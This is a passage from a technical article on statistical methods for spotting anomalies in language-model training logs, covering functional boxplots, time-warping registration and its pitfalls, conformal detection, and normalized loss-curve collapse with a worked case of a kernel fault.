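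The same procedure worked on the populations of 105 countries from 1950 to 2010. Its last stage flagged 13 countries, 12 of them in Eastern Europe and the Caucasus. Most of their populations peaked between 1980 and 1990 and then fell quickly, although the totals were not extreme.

Dai and colleagues also tested differencing. With five outliers in each simulated sample, L∞ boxplots of the raw curves detected 31% of the jumps and 17% of the short peaks. Adding boxplots of the centered and differenced curves raised both figures to 100%.

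Training logs would benefit much less, because their noise is different. Subtracting one value from the next adds their variances and removes twice their covariance:

variance of the difference = 2σ²(1 − ρ),

where ρ is the correlation between neighboring values. In these simulations, neighboring values had a correlation of about 0.97, so differencing cut the noise to about a quarter. A peak three times the noise became a change of more than 11 times the noise. If the noise in a training log is independent, ρ is zero and differencing raises the noise by 41%. The K2-Horizon spike's z-score would fall from 15 to about 10.6. Differencing a second time raises the noise to √6, or about 2.4, times its original level.

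Differencing can also hide an odd slope. When Dai and colleagues used only the raw curves and their first and second differences, L∞ depth ranked an outlier with an unusual slope 22nd of 50 on average, not much better than chance. Centering and rescaling moved it up to 4th. Likewise, the loss in the tenth training run falls only 0.00002 per step faster than in the others, far below the noise of 0.017 in the differenced losses. Comparing losses 9,000 steps apart would reveal a difference of 0.2, about 12 times that noise.

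### Evidence from training runs

No published study appears to have tested functional depth, functional boxplots or the outliergram as anomaly detectors on the loss or gradient logs of language models. The evidence for them comes from simulations and from other curves, such as records of growth, population and internet traffic. These curves are usually much shorter and smoother than a training log.

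The closest use is in reinforcement learning. In *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tanaka and Mahmood (2026) trained agents on simulated control tasks, with 100 runs per task, and drew functional boxplots of their rewards to show how much runs vary, not to detect faults. They first averaged each run into 100 bins. For one algorithm, each bin covered 100,000 steps. Episodes in these tasks last at most 1,000 steps, so each of those bins averaged about 100 episodes or more, and a single strange episode would barely change the average.

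They prefer a simpler chart that shows every run and highlights those at the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles of average reward. Each highlighted line is a real run, whereas the edge of a boxplot's box can combine pieces of many runs. But a run with a brief collapse may still have an ordinary average. Outlier detection is also limited when failures are common. On one task, about 30% of the runs failed, which made failure part of the normal variation.

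Related methods have found unusual language-model runs. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) compared 50 runs of small language models, with ten random seeds for each of five sizes. Using a method from *Latent State Models of Training Dynamics* (2023), they calculated statistics of the parameters at each checkpoint and fitted a hidden Markov model, which assigns each checkpoint to one of a few states. Most runs passed through five states in the same order. Two runs of the largest size, 410 million parameters, entered one state too early, never reached the usual next state, and later returned to earlier states.

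These two runs also finished with unusually low test scores. Their sequence of states became abnormal long before their scores fell, which supports the idea that a whole run contains information that individual values lack. However, the sequence would not have given a dependable early warning, because Van der Wal and colleagues needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 steps to predict final performance reliably. The two runs were the only ones with loss spikes, so a spike detector could have singled them out too. For most of training, the checkpoints were 1,000 steps apart, so this method could detect a brief event only if it had a lasting effect on the parameters.

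All of these comparisons need a group of similar runs. Tanaka and Mahmood acknowledge that their percentile methods are less suitable for large language models, because each run takes so much computation. Developers may train a model with hundreds of billions of parameters only once, so the runs available for comparison will usually be smaller or have different settings.

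## Aligning the time axes of runs, and what alignment hides

Runs with different settings often go through the same changes at different steps. Comparing them step by step then confuses amplitude variation, which is a difference in the height of a curve's features, with phase variation, which is a difference in their timing. Registration removes phase variation by stretching and compressing each curve's time axis until the features line up. This makes runs easier to compare, but it can shrink a spike, hide that an event came early, or match the wrong parts of two runs.

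In *Functional Data Analysis of Amplitude and Phase Variation*, Marron, Ramsay and colleagues (2015) show that averaging curves without registration can distort their shape. They averaged the spectra of 40 wines, in which the same peaks sit at slightly different positions, mainly because the wines differ in acidity. The average has lower and wider peaks than almost any single wine's spectrum, and a step in its slope that none of them has. Mean loss curves can mislead in the same way. If ten runs each have a sudden drop of 0.5 at a different step, their mean has ten drops of 0.05.

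### One alignment, step by step

Suppose runs A and B each have a loss of 2.0 for 100 steps, except for one bump. The bump rises to 2.5 over ten steps and falls back over the next ten. It peaks at step 40 in run A and at step 60 in run B. The average of the two runs at each step has two bumps that peak at 2.25, a pattern that neither run had.

To align B with A, an analyst needs a warping function h that maps each step t of A to the matching step of B. The aligned version of B is B(h(t)). Landmark registration builds h by pairing the steps of recognizable features and joining the pairs with straight lines or a smooth curve. If the only landmarks are the start, the peak and the end, and straight lines join them, h has a slope of 60/40 = 1.5 before the peak and 40/60 = 0.67 after it. Both bumps now peak at step 40, but B's bump has become lopsided, rising over 6.7 steps and falling over 15.

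Pairing the beginning and end of the bump as well preserves its shape:

| Stretch | Steps in run A | Steps in run B | Slope of h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the bump | 0 to 30 | 0 to 50 | 1.67 |
| Rise | 30 to 40 | 50 to 60 | 1 |
| Fall | 40 to 50 | 60 to 70 | 1 |
| After the bump | 50 to 100 | 70 to 100 | 0.6 |

*A functional analysis of speed profiles* (2013) uses this idea to align records of vehicles stopping at a red light. It keeps the slope at one for a 100-meter stretch around each stop. An analyst could protect known spikes in a training log the same way.

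Dynamic time warping needs no landmarks. It uses a grid with A's steps along one side and B's along the other, where each cell holds the squared difference between the two losses. Any path across the grid that never goes backward is a possible warp, and the best path is the one whose cells have the smallest total. The smallest total for reaching a cell is the cell's own value plus the smallest total among its earlier neighbors, so a computer can find the best path by working across the grid once. In the example, the best path has a total of zero. It pauses A for 20 steps until B's bump begins, and pauses B for 20 steps later on.

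For two logs of 210,000 steps each, the full grid for dynamic time warping has about 44 billion cells, so analysts would have to shorten the logs or restrict the path. Marron and colleagues also warn that the method can warp parts of the data that need no alignment. In noisy logs, it can match random peaks in one log with random peaks in the other.

### How least squares squeezes out a spike

Many registration methods choose the warp that minimizes the squared difference between the aligned curve and a reference. This works badly if the warp is very flexible. Suppose the reference run's loss is flat for 100 steps, and another run's loss is the same except for ten steps where it is 1.0 higher. Without warping, the squared error adds up to 10 × 1² = 10. A warp can reduce this to 0.1 by compressing those ten steps into a tenth of a step of reference time. Stretching the other 90 steps over the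 remaining 99.9 adds no error because the loss there is flat. If the software then samples the aligned curve at whole steps, it may miss the spike.

Statisticians call this pinching. Marron and colleagues demonstrate it on two bell-shaped curves that peak at the same time but have different heights, so the correct warp leaves the time axis unchanged. Least squares with a flexible warp instead squeezed part of the taller curve into a thin spike, which cut the error from 0.500 to 0.024. When they allowed only shifts of the whole curve, least squares correctly left the curves in place.

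Limiting the slope of h reduces the damage. With a maximum slope of 2, the ten-step spike still takes up at least five steps. But a tighter limit also leaves runs misaligned when their timing really differs by more than the limit allows.

### The Fisher-Rao method

Srivastava, Wu and colleagues (2011), in *Registration of Functional Data Using Fisher-Rao Metric*, prevent pinching by comparing slopes in a special form. For a curve f with slope f′, they define the square-root velocity function

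q(t) = sign(f′(t)) · √|f′(t)|.

If the loss rises by 0.04 per step, q is 0.2, and if it falls by 0.04 per step, q is −0.2. Warping a curve by h changes its q to q(h(t))·√h′(t). The distance between two curves is the smallest value that any warp can give to

‖q₁ − (q₂∘h)√h′‖,

where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the integrated square.

Since q² is the size of the slope, its integral is the curve's total variation, the sum of all its rises and falls. A loss that rises by 1.0 and comes back down has a total variation of 2. Squeezing this spike into half the time doubles its slopes and halves its duration, so the total is still 2 and pinching gains nothing.

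Multiplying out the square shows what the method does reward:

squared distance = ‖q₁‖² + ‖q₂‖² − 2∫ q₁ · (q₂∘h)√h′ dt.

The first two terms are the total variations, which no warp can change. The last integral, the overlap, grows when the method matches stretches where both curves rise or both fall.

### How a spike can pull the whole alignment

The method weights each part of a curve by its total variation, so a brief excursion can count as much as the rest of training. Suppose a reference run's loss falls smoothly from 11 to 0.9, for a total variation of 10.1. A second run follows the same course, but late in training its loss jumps from 0.9 to 5.4, as it did in *K2-Horizon*, and then returns to 0.9. The rise and fall each add 4.5, so the excursion accounts for 9 of the new total of 19.1, or 47%, although it may take up only a few hundred of 210,000 steps.

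Without alignment, the squared distance would be 9, all from the excursion. But the recovery from 5.4 to 0.9 is also a fall in loss, so the method can match it with ordinary learning in the reference. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the overlap of two falls of sizes D₁ and D₂ is at most √(D₁D₂). The second run has falls of 10.1 and 4.5, or 14.6 in total. Matching both with parts of the reference's fall raises the overlap from 10.1 to √(14.6 × 10.1) ≈ 12.14. The squared distance drops to 19.1 + 10.1 − 2 × 12.14, or about 4.9.

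The best warp therefore matches all of the second run's healthy training with the reference's fall in loss from 11 to 4.0, and the recovery from the spike with the reference's fall from 4.0 to 0.9. A language model's loss usually drops below 4 early in training, so the warp would line up most of the reference run with a few hundred steps of recovery.

Alignment can also match a large spike to a small bump. In *Data-Driven, Soft Alignment of Functional Data Using Shapes and Landmarks*, Guo, Wu and Srivastava (2022) aligned two curves that each had one tall peak and many small peaks from noise. The Fisher-Rao method matched each tall peak with a nearby small one. The square root helps explain this. A spike of 4.5 and a chance bump of 0.05 have an overlap of √(4.5 × 0.05) = 0.47 on the way up and the same on the way down. That is about a tenth of the overlap of two identical spikes, although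 the bump is only a ninetieth as tall.

Guo and colleagues found that penalizing large warps rarely solves this problem, because the penalty limits all warping regardless of the curves' shapes. They instead add landmarks and pull them toward each other without forcing them to coincide. *Feature Sensitive Curve Registration by Kernel Matching* (2017) changes the objective so that a warp scores higher when it brings similar values together. If one curve lacks a peak that the other has, as is usually the case when a spike occurs in only one run, the correct warp does not score lower than slightly different ones.

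### Why noisy logs need smoothing first

The noise in a raw training log would overwhelm the Fisher-Rao method. If the noise is independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, neighboring values differ by 2σ/√π on average. For σ = 0.012, this is 0.0135 per step, or about 2,800 over 210,000 steps. The descent from 11 to 0.9 is less than 1% of that total, so the method would mostly align the noise in one run with the noise in another.

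An n-step moving average divides the total variation of the noise by n. A 100-step window would still leave 28, almost three times the total variation of the descent. Reducing it to 1, a tenth of the descent's, takes a window of about 2,800 steps. That window would shrink the one-step K2-Horizon spike from 0.18 to 0.00006, and even a rise of 4.5 that lasted 151 steps would shrink to 0.24. The rise could no longer distort the alignment much, but it would also be much harder to find. A penalized spline leaves fewer small wiggles than a moving average, so it could reduce the total variation as much with milder smoothing, but it would still flatten brief spikes.

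The theory behind these methods also assumes little noise. Srivastava and colleagues' proof that the method recovers the true curve allows each observed curve to be shifted up or down by a constant, but not to fluctuate from step to step. *Statistical Process Monitoring based on Functional Data Analysis* (Centofanti, 2025) makes smoothing the first step of a general procedure for monitoring curves. *A warping function-based control chart for detecting distributional changes in damage-sensitive features* (Chen, Chen and Lei, 2026) deliberately suppresses brief events when monitoring bridge cables, because outside interference usually causes them and real damage tends to last.

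An analyst can estimate the warp from a heavily smoothed copy of a training log and look for spikes in the raw log. The analyst then uses the warp only to translate step numbers, so no spike gets stretched or squeezed. In the earlier example, the analyst would record that B's bump peaked at step 60, which corresponds to step 40 in A, and would give the bump's original height and width.

### Elastic depths

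Alignment can help to find runs with an unusual shape. Harris, Tucker and colleagues (2020), in *Elastic depths for detecting shape anomalies in functional data*, measure how typical a curve is in two ways. Amplitude distance is the Fisher-Rao distance that remains after the best alignment. Phase distance measures how much warping the alignment needed:

phase distance = arccos(∫ √h′(t) dt),

with time rescaled to run from 0 to 1. It is zero if no warping was necessary and can never exceed π/2, or about 1.57. For runs A and B, the integral is 0.3√1.67 + 0.2 + 0.5√0.6 = 0.975, so the phase distance is about 0.23.

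A curve's amplitude depth is 1/(1 + m), where m is its median amplitude distance from the curves in the sample. Phase depth uses phase distance instead. Harris and colleagues flag a curve if its depth is below

median depth − k × (highest depth − median depth),

with k = 1.8 in their tests. If the median depth is 0.5 and the highest is 0.6, the limit is 0.32. A curve with a depth of 0.5 has a median distance of 1 from the others, and a curve at the limit has one of about 2.1.

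The researchers tested amplitude depth on six types of outlier, including curves with larger waves, faster waves or a sudden jump. Each simulated sample had 90 ordinary curves and 10 outliers, with random warps and large vertical shifts added as distractions. Amplitude depth reached an average F1 score of about 0.95 to 1. Missed outliers and false alarms both lower this score, and finding nine of the ten outliers with no false alarms would give 0.95. For two of the six types, no other method in the main comparison found the outliers consistently. In a separate test with outliers in timing, phase depth was nearly perfect, though a competing method did slightly better.

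These curves were very different from training logs. Each had only 30 points, and the random variation was very smooth, with a correlation of 0.998 between neighboring values. None of the outliers was an isolated spike. The results therefore support using elastic depths on smoothed logs to find runs that follow an unusual course.

Amplitude depth also cannot detect unusual timing, because, as Harris and colleagues prove, warping a curve's time axis leaves its amplitude depth unchanged. A run that learned something 50,000 steps too early could have the same amplitude depth as a normal one. Phase depth can detect this but is insensitive to short delays. If an event halfway through a 210,000-step run comes 20 steps late, the phase distance is about 0.0001, compared with about 0.1 for a delay of 20,000 steps.

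### Conformal detection and its guarantee

A depth ranks the runs, but it does not by itself control the false-alarm rate. Conformal detection does, by comparing a new run with healthy runs that the analyst has set aside. Adams, Berman and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Anomaly Detection for Functional Data with Elastic Distance Metrics*, combine it with amplitude and phase distances:

1. Randomly assign two thirds of the healthy curves to a training set and the rest to a calibration set.
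2. Compute a central curve from the training set, the one with the smallest sum of squared amplitude distances to the others.
3. Give each calibration curve a score, the average of its amplitude and phase distances from the central curve after putting both on a common scale.
4. Score the new curve in the same way.
5. Compute p = (number of calibration curves that score at least as high + 1) / (number of calibration curves + 1).
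6. Flag the new curve if p is below a chosen level α.

With 30 healthy runs, the calibration set has 10. The smallest possible p is then 1/11 = 0.09, so the test cannot flag anything at the 5% level. At the 1% level it would need about 300 healthy runs, which is realistic for small models but not for large ones. (Adams and colleagues add a random adjustment to p when scores tie, but they still require α to be at least 1/(calibration curves + 1).)

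In simulations, ordinary curves had one smooth peak whose position varied widely. With α at 10%, the method accepted 89% to 90% of new ordinary curves, as intended. The anomalous curves had either a narrower peak or two peaks, all within the usual range of heights. Given 50 ordinary curves, the method missed about 5% of the narrow ones and 0.1% of the double ones. Given 250, it missed none. A conformal test based on the largest deviation from the mean curve missed at least 88% of both kinds. Largest deviation works well for detecting a tall spike on a shared baseline, but these anomalous curves were no taller than the ordinary ones. The simulated curves had no noise, so detection would be harder in noisy training logs.

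The method also ignores constant vertical shifts, because shifting a curve does not change its slopes. Adams and colleagues suggest adding the difference between the curves' starting values to the score. This would catch a stretch of log where the loss is 0.1 too high throughout.

The test is guaranteed to flag a healthy new curve with probability at most α if the healthy curves and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that every order of arrival is equally likely. A run with a new model size or data mixture breaks this assumption. Adams and colleagues tested electrical measurements of diodes from two production lots of the same part. At the 5% level, the test flagged 98% of the second lot when calibrated on the first, and 86% of the first when calibrated on the second. It had detected a real difference between the lots, but that difference did not mean the diodes were faulty.

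The false-alarm guarantee covers one test of one curve and sets no minimum chance of detecting an anomaly. If a developer tests 20 healthy runs at the 5% level, one false alarm is normal. Repeating the test throughout a run adds more chances of a false alarm.

### The warp as data

The information that registration removes from a curve goes into the warping function, so a monitor can look for it there. In the two-bump example, the slope of 1.67 before the bump means B took five steps for every three of A's, and the later slope of 0.6 means B caught up. In the pinching example, h covers ten steps of the log in a tenth of a step of reference time, so its slope is 100 where the spike was and about 0.9 elsewhere. This makes the spike easy to detect from the slope of h, even though it no longer appears in the aligned curve.

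Gertheiss and colleagues note that most work on phase variation focuses on aligning the curves, although newer methods analyze amplitude and phase together. In *Real-time Monitoring of Functional Data*, Centofanti, Lepore and colleagues (2022) explain that discarding the warping function is risky in monitoring because registration can force a faulty curve to resemble the healthy reference and move the signs of the fault into that function.

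The method monitors both amplitude and phase. It aligns the part of the curve recorded so far, then combines the aligned curve with the logarithm of the warp's slope and the warp's endpoints. It summarizes the combined data with functional principal components, giving amplitude and phase equal weight. It raises an alarm if the component scores are unusual or if the components leave too much of the combined data unexplained.

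In simulations by Centofanti and colleagues, their method detected more faults than monitoring without alignment or checking each value separately. Its advantage was largest when healthy curves varied a lot in timing, because without alignment, timing differences are treated as ordinary variation in height. Faults that affected only timing were harder to detect when the timing of healthy curves varied in complicated ways. They also tested the method on simulated penicillin production, with 400 healthy batches in each of four datasets and 15 types of fault, and it detected the most faults in almost every setting.

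They set each method's limits so that readings from healthy operation would fall outside them 5% of the time. In a healthy run of 210,000 training steps, that rate would put 10,500 steps outside the limits, so a training monitor would need much wider ones.

Monitoring the size and timing of changes together can reveal anomalies that neither reveals alone. Marron and colleagues mention that girls with an early growth spurt tend to have a strong one, and girls with a late spurt a weaker one. A late, strong spurt would therefore be unusual even if its timing and strength were each normal. Similarly, a drop in training loss that is both late and large could deserve investigation, even if late drops and large drops might each be ordinary.

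### When late and high look the same

The main objection to this approach is that the data may not determine which differences are in phase and which are in amplitude. Suppose two runs' losses both fall by 0.001 per step, and one is always 0.02 higher. That run could have a higher loss at the same stage of training, or it could be 20 steps behind. Both descriptions fit the data perfectly. Marron and colleagues use straight lines like these to argue that the distinction depends on what the analyst knows about the causes. *Review of Clustering Methods for Functional Data* (2022) likewise concludes that separating phase from amplitude relies heavily on prior knowledge.

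Chakraborty and Panaretos (2017), in *Functional Registration and Local Variations*, prove that the separation is unique if, before warping, every curve is a multiple of one common shape, and if the warps average out to no warp at all. If the curves combine even two shapes, the separation may not be unique. In one of their counterexamples, the same curves could come from one shape with two different warps or from two shapes with no warping. Requiring smooth curves or smooth warps does not remove the ambiguity. Their method remained fairly stable when the curves departed only slightly from a single shape.

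Training runs probably do not meet the condition exactly. The earlier group of ten runs needed two shapes, one for the overall level of the loss and one for its tilt. An alarm based on an estimated warp therefore shows that a run is unusual, but may not distinguish a late run from one whose loss is too high.

Landmarks from outside the loss curve reduce the ambiguity. Engineers know the exact steps at which the warmup ends, the data mixture changes and the learning rate starts to fall. If the warp depends only on those steps, a loss spike cannot shift it, and an event that comes early relative to the schedule stays early after alignment. Some features will remain misaligned, and a monitor needs to examine those differences in timing.

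## Comparing runs of different size without erasing their anomalies

The simplest way to align two runs is to divide each step number by the run's planned total. Step 105,000 of 210,000 then lines up with step 550,000 of 1.1 million. Unlike a fitted time warp, this conversion depends only on the planned total, so a spike cannot distort it. But it aligns only the time axes, and the losses still differ for reasons unrelated to faults.

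### Why raw losses differ

A larger model usually reaches a lower loss on the same text. A change of data can move the loss in either direction, as it did between the two phases of the largest K2-Horizon model. Larger batches make the loss less noisy, so a rise that is ordinary in a small-batch run can be unusual in a large-batch run. The loss also usually drops further as the learning rate decays, so a healthy run at a constant rate can look worse late in training than a run whose rate is already falling.

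Runs can also use different tokenizers, so their losses per token aren't directly comparable. The smallest *K2-Horizon* model has a vocabulary of 64,256 tokens and the others have 250,624, so the smallest model splits the same text into more tokens. Suppose one model splits a page into 500 tokens with an average loss of 1.0, and another splits it into 600 with an average loss of 0.9. The second model has a lower loss per token but a higher total loss on the page (540 versus 500), so it predicts the page less well.

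### Steps, tokens or fraction of training

Three K2-Horizon runs show how far the possible time axes diverge. Each row gives the halfway point of a run.

| Run | Step | Tokens seen | Tokens per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9B | 300,000 | 2.5 trillion | 8.4 million |
| 7B | 550,000 | 11.0 trillion | 19.9 million |
| 375B, phase 1 | 105,000 | 3.5 trillion | 33.6 million |

Steps are the natural unit for the optimizer and the software, because Adam's running averages and the gaps between checkpoints both span a set number of steps. Tokens are the natural unit for data, because two runs that read the same text in the same order reach a given document at the same token count. The fraction of training completed is the natural unit for the learning-rate schedule, and loss curves of different models line up best when plotted against it.

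An analyst who converts to fractions can still lose spikes by resampling the logs. Picking 10,000 evenly spaced points from each run would keep one step in 110 from the 7B run and one in 21 from the first phase of the 375B run. If each had 100 one-step spikes, the analyst would see, on average, about one from the 7B run and five from the first phase of the 375B run.

It is safer to keep every row and label it with all three numbers. *Scaling with Collapse* (Bergsma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) recommends logging the fraction of data beside the step count, as well as restarts and statistics on microbatches (the portions of a batch that the hardware processes at one time).

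### Normalized loss and collapse

Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*, found a way to put the losses on a common scale as well. They define the normalized loss at fraction x of training as

ℓ(x) = (L(x) − L₀) / (L(1) − L₀),

where L(1) is the run's final loss and L₀ is the irreducible loss, an estimate of what would remain with unlimited parameters and data. Every normalized curve ends at 1. They trained transformers with about 10 to 80 million parameters on chess games and generated images, and the normalized curves of different sizes nearly coincided all the way through training. They call this collapse.

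Their explanation starts from a common formula for the loss of a model with p parameters after t tokens, in units that remove the constants:

L = L₀ + t^(−μ) + p^(−ν).

The second term shrinks with more training and the third with a larger model. Computation is proportional to t × p, so on a fixed budget, doubling the model halves the training. Setting the derivative of the loss to zero shows that the best split satisfies

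μ t^(−μ) = ν p^(−ν).

At the end of such a run, the training term is therefore r = ν/μ times the size term. At an earlier fraction x, the training term was larger by a factor of x^(−μ), so

ℓ(x) = (r·x^(−μ)·p^(−ν) + p^(−ν)) / (r·p^(−ν) + p^(−ν)) = (r·x^(−μ) + 1) / (r + 1).

The number of parameters cancels, and all sizes share one curve.

For example, let μ = ν = 0.5, and suppose a small model ends training with both terms at 0.2 and a larger one with both at 0.1. A quarter of the way through, each model's training term is twice its final value, so the normalized losses are 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 for the small model and 0.3/0.2 = 1.5 for the larger one. If the analyst forgot to subtract an irreducible loss of 1.5, the normalized losses would be 2.1/1.9 ≈ 1.11 and 1.8/1.7 ≈ 1.06, and the curves would no longer match.

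The formula describes training at a constant learning rate. Using an approximate model of gradient noise, Qiu and colleagues argue that a decaying schedule changes the curves for all sizes by the same factor, provided the learning rate depends only on x. In their experiments, decay made the curves match more closely. For up to the last half of training, normalized curves from runs of different sizes varied less than unnormalized curves from runs of one size with different random seeds.

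This precision comes from dividing each run's loss curve by its own final loss. If an unlucky seed makes the reducible loss 1% too high both halfway through and at the end, the division cancels the error. It also cancels lasting anomalies. Suppose a fault makes the loss 1% too high from 30% of the way through training until the end. Because the final loss is also 1% too high, the normalized curve lies 1% below the reference before the fault and matches it afterward, so the deviation appears in the healthy part of the run instead of the faulty part.

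### When curves should collapse

Bergsma and colleagues, at the chip company Cerebras, extended the method to language models with up to 3.9 billion parameters. They found that three settings must match before the curves collapse:

1. The number of training tokens per parameter. A higher ratio makes the normalized loss fall earlier and then flatten.
2. The optimizer timescale, τ = B/(ηλD), where B is the batch size in tokens, η the peak learning rate, λ the weight decay and D the total number of training tokens.
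3. The learning-rate schedule, as a function of the fraction of training.

The timescale τ is the fraction of a run over which past updates continue to influence the parameters. Weight decay shrinks every parameter by a fraction ηλ at each step, where η is the learning rate and λ is the weight decay coefficient, so an update fades over about 1/(ηλ) steps. For the 7B K2-Horizon model, η was 0.0003 and λ was 0.06, which gives about 56,000 steps. The run had 1.1 million steps, so τ was about 0.05. At a constant learning rate, a small τ makes the loss fall quickly but leaves it noisier and higher at the end. If the learning rate decays to zero, the parameters average updates over more steps as the rate falls, and a small τ produces a large drop in loss late in the run.

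Meta's Llama-2 models did not meet these conditions. The 7B model saw about 290 tokens per parameter and the 70B model saw 29. Their timescales also differed, and their normalized curves do not match. Bergsma and colleagues trained their own family, Celerity, with five sizes in groups of 20, 80 and 234 tokens per parameter. Within each group, the normalized curves largely collapsed onto one another.

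The conditions may be looser than this suggests. The four K2-Horizon models trained on 22 trillion tokens saw between about 680 and 5,800 tokens per active parameter, yet their normalized curves nearly coincide. The K2 Team did make the timescale τ roughly proportional to the inverse square root of this ratio. But at such high ratios all the curves flatten early, so a chart may not show small differences in shape.

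Bergsma and colleagues got the best match by dividing the whole loss by its final value, without subtracting L₀. According to the derivation above, this should make the match worse, and they leave explaining the discrepancy to future work. Collapse is therefore better established as an observation than as a theory, and a monitor should measure how well healthy runs match each other before it treats a mismatch as an anomaly.

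Some mismatches between runs are harmless. Celerity's warmup lasted 375 million tokens or 10% of training, whichever was shorter. In the group with 20 tokens per parameter, that is 7% of the smallest run but 0.5% of the largest, and Bergsma and colleagues attribute small early deviations to this difference. Weight norm, the overall size of a model's weights, can also make loss curves differ. In *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of runs with different learning rates but the same ratio of learning rate to weight norm. In 26 such comparisons, the losses differed by a median of 0.0025 on average over the run, and never by more than 0.005. Two runs with the same learning rate can therefore have different losses if their weight norms differ, which is a reason to log the norm.

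Liu and colleagues also measured how much healthy runs differ by chance. In a model with 124 million parameters, changing only the random starting weights moved the loss by 0.011 on average, and changing only the data order moved it by 0.016. A difference of 0.01 at a single step between such a run and its reference would therefore be unremarkable.

### The Celerity 1.8B run

Bergsma and colleagues' best evidence for monitoring with a reference comes from a fault in one of their own runs, which trained the 1.8-billion-parameter Celerity model on 424 billion tokens (234 per parameter). Smoothing the raw training loss helped reveal a sudden rise, but only after 90% of training. It was natural to suspect that the data near the end repeated earlier text.

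They then normalized the loss and compared it with the curve of the 500-million-parameter model from the same group. The two curves had begun to separate at about 60% of training, roughly 127 billion tokens before the loss visibly rose. The problem was not visible in the raw loss because it was still falling. For example, if a loss should fall from 2.00 to 1.90 over some stretch but falls only to 1.92, the shortfall is visible only by comparison with the expected loss.

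Because the job had restarted on a different hardware allocation at about 60%, the earlier date let the team investigate what the restart had changed instead of the late data. They tested different batch sizes and measured how far each test departed from the reference. The cause was a numerical error in the kernel, or low-level program, that computed the loss, and it occurred only at certain microbatch sizes. They fixed the kernel and restarted from a point before the separation, and the run then followed the reference closely.

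In this case the reference helped to date the fault, test possible causes and confirm the repair. This one case does not establish how reliable an automatic alarm would be. In the same 234-token group, the larger models' curves also separated from the others late in training. Bergsma and colleagues found that these models were improving disproportionately on the training data, while their loss on held-out text followed the expected trend. An alarm based only on training loss would not distinguish this from a fault.

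A fixed held-out set can help with that distinction because changes in the training data don't alter it. In the 80-token group, Bergsma and colleagues evaluated checkpoints at every 5% of training on the same 493 million tokens, and those curves also collapsed, except at the first few checkpoints. But in a 200,000-step run, these evaluations would be 10,000 steps apart and would miss any brief event that left no lasting damage.

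### Normalizing before the final loss is known

The final loss is unknown while a model is still training. Bergsma and colleagues considered extrapolating it from smaller models but chose early-align, which selects the divisor that best matches the new curve to the smallest model's normalized curve between 25% and 50% of training. The fault in the 1.8B run began later, at about 60%, so it could not affect the divisor.

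A fault during the steps used to fit the divisor would change the divisor and partly hide the anomaly. Suppose a run has 100,000 steps, the first 25,000 are used for fitting, and the loss is 2% too high for 5,000 of those 25,000. If every step counts about equally, the divisor comes out 0.4% too high. After division, the anomaly looks like a rise of 1.6%, and the rest of the run appears 0.4% too low.

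A lasting shift can disappear completely. If the loss becomes 2% too high at 20% of training and stays there, the divisor is also 2% too high, so the normalized curve matches the reference exactly from then on. Only the first fifth of the run looks wrong, appearing 2% too low.

Using the median ratio between the two curves would protect the divisor from an excursion that covers a small part of the fitting stretch, but not from a shift that fills it. Extrapolating from smaller models avoids this problem because it does not use the current run's loss, but errors in the extrapolation would move the whole normalized curve up or down. It is useful to compute both divisors, since a 2% disagreement is a reason to recheck the extrapolation and the fitting stretch.

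Early-align barely responds to a brief spike, but other steps in the comparison remove spikes. Bergsma and colleagues, who studied the shapes of loss curves, averaged each curve over 100 steps to reduce the noise in runs with small batches. The same averaging would turn the one-step K2-Horizon spike, a 20% rise from 0.89 to 1.07, into a 0.2% rise lasting 100 steps. That is about a tenth of the 2% shift in the example above and too small to notice on most charts.

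The K2 Team did not smooth its chart of normalized losses but plotted only every hundredth step, so a one-step spike has a 1% chance of appearing. The chart also omits the erased branches. Smoothing may be unavoidable for image generators. *Abra* (2026) reports that the losses of a family of diffusion models also collapse, but that the curves are so noisy that comparing them requires a moving average.

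### Alarms that use control runs

A reference can also be a group of healthy runs of the same size. Kakati (2026), in *Improving Signals, Declining Encoder*, tested whether comparing a run with such controls produces better alarms than comparing it with its own history. This was a known-answer test, in which the researcher knows when something went wrong and can check whether the monitor detected it.

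Kakati trained small image encoders without labels. A program generated the images from three known factors, two for the shape of a pattern and one for its energy. At each checkpoint, Kakati used a simple linear model to try to recover the factors from the encoder's output. In nine of ten runs with the default settings, the encoder learned the factors and then abruptly lost part of what it had learned. The training loss kept trending downward throughout.

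The monitors could not use the factors. They tracked the training loss and other statistics that need no labels, and applied three standard tests for a sudden change. Kakati calibrated them in two ways. With the run's own history, the mean and standard deviation from epochs 30 to 60 defined normal behavior (an epoch here is 500 training steps). With control runs, the monitor compared the signal's latest change with the median change in four healthy runs at the same epoch:

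z(e) = (d(e) − median change in the controls at epoch e) / s.

Here d(e) is the signal's change over the last ten epochs, and s is a median-based estimate of how much the controls normally vary. Suppose a signal rises by 3, 4, 4 and 5 in the four controls between epochs 90 and 100, and by 7 in the monitored run. With s = 0.5, z is (7 − 4)/0.5 = 6. If the monitored run had also risen by 4, z would be zero, even if the signal had been flat until then. The main advantage of control runs is that they can show when a sudden change is a normal part of training.

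Neither calibration worked well. Even the best combination of signal and test, chosen afterwards, raised an alarm within ten epochs of the onset in only 9 of 26 declines. Using controls gave mixed results:

- For one signal, the ratio of the features' largest to smallest spread, the controls greatly reduced false alarms and left the number of timely alarms about the same.
- For another, an estimate of how many dimensions the features occupy, one of the tests gained timely alarms but also went off in most of the healthy runs with the same settings.

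Own-history calibration had the same weakness as early-align. Seven of the 26 declines began between epochs 30 and 60, so the monitor's baseline included part of the decline. Calibrating on completed control runs avoids this, but the controls must resemble the monitored run. Kakati's controls used a different distribution of shapes, and there were only four for each version of the network. Kakati also designed the control method after seeing the first results, so the comparison between the two calibration methods is exploratory.

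The choice of signal mattered far more than the choice of reference, since a reference run cannot reveal a change that the logged signal does not contain. After the declines began, the damaged runs scored better than the healthy ones on eight of the eleven main signals. Another signal, which Kakati first computed by mistake, used groups of images with the same energy but different shapes. With the control reference, two of the tests on this signal caught 23 to 25 of the 26 declines, with at most one false alarm in 13 healthy runs. But building those groups requires knowing the factors behind the images, which developers don't know for ordinary training data.

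### Why spike detection should come first

A monitor that both looks for spikes and compares runs has to do one of these first. The argument for starting with spikes has four premises:

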